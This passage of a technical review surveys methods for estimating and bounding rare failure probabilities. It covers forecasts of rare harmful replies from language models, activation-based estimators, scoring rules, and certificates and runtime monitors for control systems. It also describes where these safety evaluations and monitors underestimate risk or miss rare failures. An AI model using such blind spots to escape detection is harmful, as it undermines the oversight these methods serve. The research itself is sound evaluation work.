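| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1 means wrong by a factor of ten. The log-normal curve, which was fitted to typical queries, again predicted the extreme ones poorly. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail line.

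The tail line was within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability in 72% of cases. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. For most deployment sizes, increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from about 2 orders of magnitude to between 1.2 and 1.5.

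The forecasts were much better in two other tests. One estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling many replies to each query, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. In the other, a model answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, under different instructions about its role. The average error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit.

Jones and colleagues state two main assumptions, that the test set is large enough to reach the straight part of the tail and that its queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. They did not test what happens if users change their queries after seeing how the model responds. They also note that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test set. Going from 90,000 queries to a billion would extend the line by another four orders of magnitude, where nobody has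 checked it.

Angell and colleagues point out that these forecasts relied on the probability of one handwritten harmful answer, because sampling replies took a lot of compute. They instead used importance sampling to estimate the risk for a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, and from those estimates accurately predicted how likely the riskiest of the remaining requests was to exceed a given level. This was a much easier test than forecasting new kinds of query, because the remaining set was only 2.3 times as large and consisted of rewordings of the same requests.

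### When the line is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate the forecast's error into three parts:

- **Noise.** The line depends on a few random scores. With ten points and the usual way of ranking them, it tends to be too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.
- **Curvature.** If the tail of the scores is heavier than exponential, the line is too low. If it is lighter, the line is too high.
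- **A missing kind of query.** If a rare and dangerous kind of query appears in use but not in the test set, the line is too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among another 2,050 by 1.8 orders of magnitude. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but eight of the 40 comparable sets of prompts had larger underestimates.

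These results are less favourable than those of Jones and colleagues, possibly because the earlier study used a single set of instructions to generate all the queries about each substance. Those queries may have been more alike than real users' prompts.

The most serious objection to extrapolation is that the sample may not include the kind of query that causes the failure, and the same problem arises in physical systems. Suppose the delivery drone loses radio contact in 1 landing in 100,000 and then ends up about 100 metres away. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 recorded landings include no such loss. If they include none, the largest 1% of deviations start at about 2.6 metres and exceed this by 0.32 metres on average. With an exponential tail, the estimated chance of a deviation above 50 metres is about 10⁻⁶⁷. Even with a heavier tail, with a shape parameter of 0.2 and the same scale,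 the estimate is only 3.5 in 10 billion, almost 30,000 times too low. Fitting a better curve to the recorded landings would not help, because they contain no information about what happens when contact is lost.

Extrapolation is worth considering because the alternatives are also limited. A thousand test queries without a failure support an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate, but they can't show how far below that limit the rate is. Importance sampling can estimate the probability of much rarer events, but it has to make the system fail often, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Extrapolation takes little computation and can give a warning before the first failure. A high forecast is a good reason to investigate, but a low one is weak evidence of safety without separate evidence that the test set includes every important way the system can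 fail.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method that changed the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2.

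Making a model more predictable does not necessarily make it safer. In an early version of the password game without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks adjustments that would directly raise a query's risk. Its training queries must also include the rare, dangerous kinds, so it cannot remove a danger that nobody thought to include.

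### Looking inside the network

Analyzing a network's internal calculations might reveal that a failure is possible even if no test has produced it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an extreme example where estimating an outcome's probability is much easier than finding an input that causes it. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is infeasible, but if we treat the output as random, the chance that any given input produces it is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

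The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, hopes to make similar estimates for neural networks. A network is a series of layers, each turning one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The center proposes to start from the distribution of inputs and calculate an approximate distribution of the activations after each layer. The distribution after the last layer gives the probability of a harmful output. The simplest version keeps only the means and covariances, so it is moment matching with layers in place of time steps.

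The approximation can also lose information in the same way. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and a later layer recalculates it and checks that the answers agree. The answers always agree, but an approximation that cannot track how the property depends on the input treats them as two separate coin flips and gives a 50% chance of disagreement. Drawing a lasting model error again at random at every step has a similar effect.

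Wu and Hilton tested a simpler approach that fits a distribution only to the activations near the output. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text as input. The rare event was that a particular token became the model's most likely next token. They varied the prompt and always took the most likely token, whereas Yang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and let the reply vary.

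The study ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and kind of text to get reference probabilities, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so most of these tokens would be unlikely to appear even once in plain Monte Carlo sampling.

The main activation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each observed set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from every sample with the second part from every other sample. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose an output requires an unusual value in each part, and each value has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000. The original samples would contain each value about 6.6 times, but probably never both together. About 43 of the artificial samples would have both, which gives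 the correct estimate of 1 in 100 million.

Two forms of importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the target token, performed best, followed by QLD. The worst method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and it was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton still think activation methods are promising because they don't have to find an input that causes the failure. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to training on the failures that the search finds, which developers already do. An activation method might also reduce failures that no search can find.

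### Uncorrelated but not independent

The ranking depends on how the comparison penalizes errors. Wu and Hilton used a score that becomes infinite when an estimate is zero, and importance sampling often gave estimates of zero. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers. Someone estimating an unknown risk would not have those answers.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduced a proper scoring rule that avoids this adjustment. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

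∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the relative penalty for underestimates. If ε is negligible, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high when α is 1.5, but almost five times the penalty when α is 2.

They also developed a splitting method that works on activations drawn from a fitted distribution instead of on text. On Wu and Hilton's test problems with α = 1.5, it beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD beat the splitting method because QLD tended to overestimate, which is penalized less at this setting.

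Parulekar and Liu attribute QLD's overestimates, which were largest for the rarest tokens, to its assumption that uncorrelated activations are independent. For example, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a random point on the unit circle are uncorrelated, but they can never both exceed 0.9, because the point would then lie outside the circle. Each coordinate exceeds 0.9 about 14% of the time, so treating the coordinates as independent would give this impossible event a probability of about 2%.

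Dependence can also cause underestimates if unusual values tend to occur together. So although QLD tended to overestimate in these tests, it may not do so elsewhere.

The splitting method has a similar weakness because its fitted distribution also treats the activations as independent after removing their correlations. The distribution gives each activation a heavy tail, which worked much better than a bell curve in preliminary tests. The method still badly underestimated some probabilities, and Parulekar and Liu attribute these errors to a mismatch between the fitted tails and the real ones. Splitting can also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

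Some of the measured error comes from the reference probabilities. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%. That error is still small compared with the methods' typical errors.

### Estimating outputs without samples

Activation methods that fit a distribution to ordinary samples can still miss a mechanism that was inactive in all of them. Later work from the Alignment Research Center, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), calculates the distribution of activations directly from the network's weights instead of from samples.

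They describe the distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the covariances, and the third-order ones measure lopsidedness, which moment matching discards. A bell curve's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so including more of them corrects the bell-curve approximation step by step. If a network has n units per layer and the calculation includes cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error shrinks roughly as 1/nᴷ.

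To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues estimated the chance that a value inside a network with 256 units per layer would exceed a high threshold. They used cumulants up to the third order and about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. The relative error was below 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, which is about a hundred times rarer than one event in 5,695 samples. The method beat every alternative they tested down to probabilities of almost 1 in 57 million.

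These networks had random, untrained weights. Training gives the weights structure that the error analysis does not cover, and a dangerous mechanism would be part of that structure. Depth also limits the method. In tests on average outputs rather than rare events, it was 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling for networks with four hidden layers, but its fourth-order version was less efficient than sampling for networks with eight. Finally, the method needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which is available for a board game but not for the messages people send to a language model.

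Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as partly structured and partly random. They expect that finding the structured part would require a record of how the network was trained, and they leave this as an open problem.

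## Which methods give an upper bound instead of an estimate?

Some methods calculate an upper bound on the failure probability from the mean and variance, while others follow the worst-case error through the rollout or use a score that is high wherever the system fails. These bounds may be far too high, but they cannot be too low as long as their assumptions hold, whereas an estimate can be far too low without any sign of a problem.

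### A bound from the mean and variance

The mean and variance that moment matching uses also give a bound that holds whatever the shape of the distribution. Cantelli's inequality states that if X has mean μ and variance σ², then for any positive a

P(X ≥ μ + a) ≤ σ² / (σ² + a²)

The proof starts with any number s ≥ 0. If X − μ is at least a, then (X − μ + s)² is at least (a + s)². The average of (X − μ + s)² is σ² + s². The probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level, so the probability that X − μ is at least a is at most (σ² + s²)/(a + s)². This is smallest when s = σ²/a, where it equals the bound above.

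In the drone example, where 0.1% of drones end up about 100 metres away, the mean is 0.1 metres and the variance is 10.99. The 50-metre threshold is 49.9 metres above the mean, so a is 49.9 and the bound is 0.44%. The true chance of exceeding the threshold is 0.1%, and the matched bell curve gave about 2 × 10⁻⁵¹.

However, the bound falls slowly with distance. At k standard deviations above the mean, it is 1/(1 + k²), which is 4.2% at the dock robot's edge. A bound of one in a million would require the edge to be 1,000 standard deviations, or 23 metres, from the line.

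No formula that uses only the mean and variance can give a tighter bound, because some distribution reaches this one exactly. For the drone, that distribution puts 0.44% of the probability at 50 metres and the rest 12 cm on the other side of the pad. If the analyst also knows that the dock robot's bumps follow a bell curve, a similar argument with exp(sX) in place of the square gives a tighter bound of exp(−4.75²/2), or about 13 in a million. That bound fails if the bumps have a heavy tail, but Cantelli's still holds as long as the variance is right.

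Cantelli's inequality is guaranteed to give an upper bound on the risk only if the variance used is the true one or an upper limit on it. After the drone's next step, moment matching gives a variance of 1 instead of 11. Putting 1 into the inequality gives 0.04%, which is below the true risk.

### Bounding the error one step at a time

Polymenakos and colleagues proposed a bound for Gaussian process forecasts that does not need the variance of later states. It surrounds the predicted state at each step t with a region of size Kₜ. Let eₜ be the distance between the actual and predicted states. The next state can leave its region in two ways:

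- The current state is inside its region, but the next step takes it too far from the prediction.
- The current state is already outside its region.

The method bounds the first case by the worst starting point in the current region. For the second, it assumes that the next state always leaves. This gives

P(eₜ₊₁ > Kₜ₊₁) ≤ P(some state in the region moves too far) + P(eₜ > Kₜ)

The published version multiplies the first term by the chance that the current state is inside its region, which makes little difference when that chance is close to 1. The simpler sum does not assume that errors at different steps are independent, so it still holds when a persistent model error links them.

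The failure allowance adds up over the rollout, so 2% per step becomes 10% after five steps. To keep the total to one in a million over 1,000 steps, each step can add at most one in a billion. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, this smaller allowance requires regions only a few times wider than the 2% allowance does. Assuming the worst starting point again at every step loosens the bound more.

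Polymenakos and colleagues tested the method on the mountain car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They trained a model on 500 random actions, chose a sequence of five new actions and calculated regions that should contain at least 90% of trajectories. In 1,000 runs of the simulated car itself, 91.6% stayed inside. But the regions widened quickly. The margin around the prediction grew from 0.02 to 0.225 for position and from 0.02 to 0.595 for velocity, more than the highest speed predicted at any step.

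Regions can also shrink if a controller corrects deviations. For a two-dimensional system with a controller from PILCO, the margin in one coordinate fell from 0.165 to 0.005 in five steps. Across six tests with feedback or linear dynamics, between 3.5% and 9.6% of transitions violated the bounds, within the allowed 10%. The regions also contained the rollouts that moment matching missed in the shrinking-variance experiment. All these tests allowed a 5% or 10% risk of violations, so they do not show how wide the regions would be for a risk of one in a million.

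### Mixtures with a certified error

A Gaussian mixture can represent a split between futures, but pruning and merging introduce errors of unknown size. Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification*, build the mixture in a way that limits the error:

1. Divide the possible states into cells, and choose a representative point in each.
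2. Calculate the probability of each cell.
3. Apply the exact transition law to each representative point. With bell-curve noise, this gives one bell curve per cell.
4. Add up the bell curves, weighted by the cells' probabilities, and repeat.

The measure of error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Each step introduces error only by treating every state in a cell as if it were at the representative point. The bound on the total error is the sum of the bounds for each step, and using more cells can make it as small as desired.

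A small total variation error can still be too large for rare events, because it would have to be smaller than the probability of the event itself. If the error is at most 0.01 and the probability of a disaster under the mixture is one in a million, the true probability could be anywhere from zero to just over 1%.

A tight bound over a long rollout takes an enormous number of cells. For the dock robot, with cells 1 mm wide, each step can add an error of up to 1.8 percentage points, so after 56 steps the error bound exceeds 100% and is useless. Reducing the bound to one in a million after 1,000 steps would take about five billion cells, each narrower than an atom.

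In *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025) object that the total variation bound grows at every step even if the system corrects its deviations. They use Wasserstein distance instead, which in the version used here is the smallest possible root mean square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The dock robot's steering shrinks old errors by a tenth at each step, so with 1 mm cells the bound levels off at about 0.26 cm, however long the rollout is.

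Wasserstein distance alone does not limit the error in an event's probability. If one forecast puts every robot 0.1 mm short of the edge and another puts every robot 0.1 mm past it, the distance between them is only 0.2 mm, but the chance of a fall is zero in one and 100% in the other. The solution is to add a margin m around the failure set. Pair each possible true state with a state in the approximate distribution so that the root mean square distance between partners is W. If the true state is a failure, then either its partner is within m of failure or the two are more than m apart. Therefore

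P(failure) ≤ P(approximate state within m of failure) + (W/m)²

With a margin of 1 cm, W must be at most 0.001 cm for the last term to be one in a million. Making W that small for the dock robot takes roughly 75,000 cells. At a late step where the true risk is one in a million, the approximate chance that the robot is past the edge or within 1 cm of it is about 8 in a million. Adding the last term gives a bound of 9 in a million.

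Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation*, derive a bound that needs no margin when the limit is a straight line or flat plane. The bound holds because noise prevents the mixture from concentrating too much probability near the limit. The squared error in the probability is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance. For the dock robot, a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 cm allows an error of up to 2.8%, so a bound with a margin is much better for rare events.

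The experiments by Prattis and colleagues also show that a practical controller can fail to meet the conditions of its theorem. They simulated a planar robot that had to approach a line without crossing it, under noise whose distribution had two peaks. The controller based on mixtures crossed the line in some of its 20 runs. One based on a single bell curve never did, though it performed 6% worse on the control objective. Prattis and colleagues attribute the crossings partly to using only three representative points, when the theorem requires a sufficiently large number. The theorem also covers only a plan made in advance, not a controller that keeps replanning.

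*Learning Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems for Formal Uncertainty Propagation and Probabilistic Evaluation* (Amorese and Lahijanian, 2026) presents a method designed for rare events that works backwards from the failure. It applies to systems whose only randomness is in the starting state. The method uses coordinates in which all starting states are equally likely, so the failure probability is the volume of the set of starting states that lead to failure. It approximates this volume with a Taylor series in time and adds a bound on the remainder.

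The rarity of the failure does not affect the accuracy of the series. On a two-dimensional oscillator, the bound was tight for an event that very few of 10,000 simulations reached. It stayed tight for forecasts of about three time units and then loosened quickly. Results for a four-dimensional cart and pole were similar.

### A score that does not rise on average

The bounds so far get weaker as errors build up, or apply to one step at a time. A supermartingale certificate can bound the chance of failing at any time without forecasting the distribution at all. It is a score V(x) for each state x that meets three conditions:

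- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every failure state.
- From any state that is not a failure, the average score after the next step is no higher than the current score.

Stop each rollout when it fails, or at step T if it has not failed. The score does not rise on average at any step, so its average when the rollouts stop is at most V(x₀), the score of the starting state. Rollouts that failed have a score of at least 1, and the others have a score of at least zero, so this average is at least the fraction that failed. Therefore

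P(failure by step T) ≤ V(x₀)

The right-hand side does not depend on T, so it also bounds the chance of ever failing. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, state the general result, Ville's inequality. If a nonnegative process starts at 1 and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) uses the same argument for continuous-time systems.

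If the growth example instead multiplies X by exp(0.1Wₜ − 0.005) at each step, the average of X stays at 1. When failure means reaching 10, the score X/10 meets all three conditions and starts at 0.1. The chance that X ever reaches 10 is therefore at most 10%, however long the rollout runs. The true figure is about 9.4%.

Many systems have no such certificate with a starting score below 1. The dock robot is certain to fall eventually, because bell-curve bumps have no maximum size. For a limited horizon, the score may be allowed to rise by up to c per step on average, and the bound becomes V(x₀) + cT. The score

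V(x) = exp(0.08(x² − 10.9²))

works for the dock robot. It is 1 at the edge, about 75 millionths at the line, and rises by at most 11.4 millionths per step on average. The chance of a fall within 1,000 steps is therefore at most 1.15%. Adding up the chances at the individual steps gives about 0.1%, so the certificate is more than ten times too high.

A better score would reduce the gap. The best score is the exact chance of failing in the remaining steps from each state, since it meets the conditions and equals the true risk at the start. Like the ideal measure of progress for splitting, it is as hard to calculate as the original probability. But an approximation that passes the three checks still gives a valid upper bound, because a poor score only makes the bound too high.

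### Scores learned by neural networks

For a nonlinear system with several state variables, a suitable formula is hard to guess, so *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to provide the score. The resulting certificates prove that, with at least a stated probability, a system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe region.

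A learning program proposes a score, and a separate verifier checks the conditions on a grid. To cover the states between grid points, the verifier uses a limit on how steeply the score can change. If it finds a violation, it either makes the grid finer there or returns the state to the learning program as a counterexample. The learning program also adjusts the controller, so the certificate may apply to a somewhat different controller than the one the developers started with.

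The score has to be very steep to certify a small risk. Badings and colleagues scale it to be at most 1 at the start, so it must be at least a million in the unsafe region to certify a risk of one in a million. They therefore train the network on the logarithm of the score, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also calculate tighter limits on how steep the network can be.

With both changes, the program certified a success probability of 99.9999% on all four two-dimensional test systems, in 42 to 175 seconds on average. Without them, it certified 99.9% on the easiest system, 80% on two others and nothing on the fourth within the 30-minute limit. Plain Monte Carlo would need three million rollouts without a failure to show that the risk is equally low, which would take about 35 days at one second per rollout.

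The results get worse as the number of state variables rises:

| System | Highest success probability certified | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Four systems with two variables | 99.9999% | 42–175 seconds |
| Triple integrator, three variables | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot, three variables | 99.99% | 400 seconds |
| Preliminary test with four variables | 99.99% | up to 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 attempts |

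The number of points in a grid with fixed spacing grows exponentially with the number of variables. Of the other certified methods, the one by Prattis and colleagues can also need exponentially more components for a given accuracy as variables are added. The one by Amorese and Lahijanian needs about 24 times as much memory for each extra variable, at the settings they used for the cart and pole. Plain Monte Carlo avoids this exponential growth.

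Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) place representative points only where there is substantial probability, and they applied this method to a system with ten variables. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), Abate, Contro and colleagues propose getting scores from reinforcement learning, which already handles large systems. A value function gives the total future reward a controller can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Abate and colleagues prove that, with a suitable reward, subtracting this function from a constant gives a valid certificate.

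That could make certificates much easier to find, but the program must still check the conditions everywhere. The theorem covers only controllers that meet their specification with probability 1, so it does not yet bound small failure probabilities. Abate and colleagues tested it on a finite grid world, where they could calculate the value function exactly.

### When the model is wrong

Every bound in this section applies to a mathematical model. Polymenakos and colleagues assume that the true dynamics are a random function drawn from their Gaussian process. Amorese and Lahijanian bound the probability for a learned model but not the error in learning it. Badings and colleagues assume known dynamics and noise with a maximum size. A wrong assumption about the tail of the noise can invalidate a certificate. With the heavy-tailed bumps considered earlier, for example, the dock robot's average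 score after one step is infinite.

One way to handle model error is to require the certificate to hold for every plausible model. Suppose a worn wheel could raise the dock robot's factor from 0.9 to as much as 0.95. A score of the same form, with 0.038 in place of 0.08, gives a valid bound for every factor in that range, but the bound on a fall within 1,000 steps rises from 1.15% to about 53%. This bound holds whether the factor is constant or changes at every step, so it does not treat a persistent model error as independent noise at each step.

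An operator who puts the chance of a worn wheel at 1% can combine the two bounds to get 0.99 × 1.15% + 0.01 × 53%, or about 1.7%. Any such total must also include the chance that no model in the range is right. A certified risk of one in a million therefore means little if the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving out something dangerous.

Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, allow the starting state and the noise to follow any distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the assumed one. They prove that the resulting uncertainty settles at a finite level if the system shrinks deviations. For the dock robot, an error of w in the noise distribution can cause a long-run error of up to 10w. With a 1 cm margin and an allowed failure probability of one in a million, the noise distribution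 would have to be accurate to within 0.0001 cm. Adding a 10 cm jump in one step in a million changes the distribution by 0.01 cm, which is 100 times that limit.

Another response is to check the certificate while the system runs. Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor places imaginary bets that the score will rise by more than the certificate allows. Its wealth starts at 1, grows when the score rises too much, and shrinks otherwise. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can increase the wealth on average. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one.

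In the main example, a robot climbs a hill in small steps and slips backwards a quarter of the time. The score is its distance from the target. If the monitor always bets the maximum, each forward step multiplies its wealth by 0.75 and each slip multiplies it by 1.75. If the robot starts to slip half the time, the monitor's wealth typically reaches 100 after about 34 steps.

The guarantee limits how often the monitor raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses a violation. In Giacobbe and colleagues' simulations with altered dynamics, the monitor detected violations effectively. A change that affects ordinary steps, such as more frequent slipping, soon leaves evidence. But if the model leaves out a rare fault, such as the controller crash considered earlier, the monitor will usually have no evidence of it until the robot falls.
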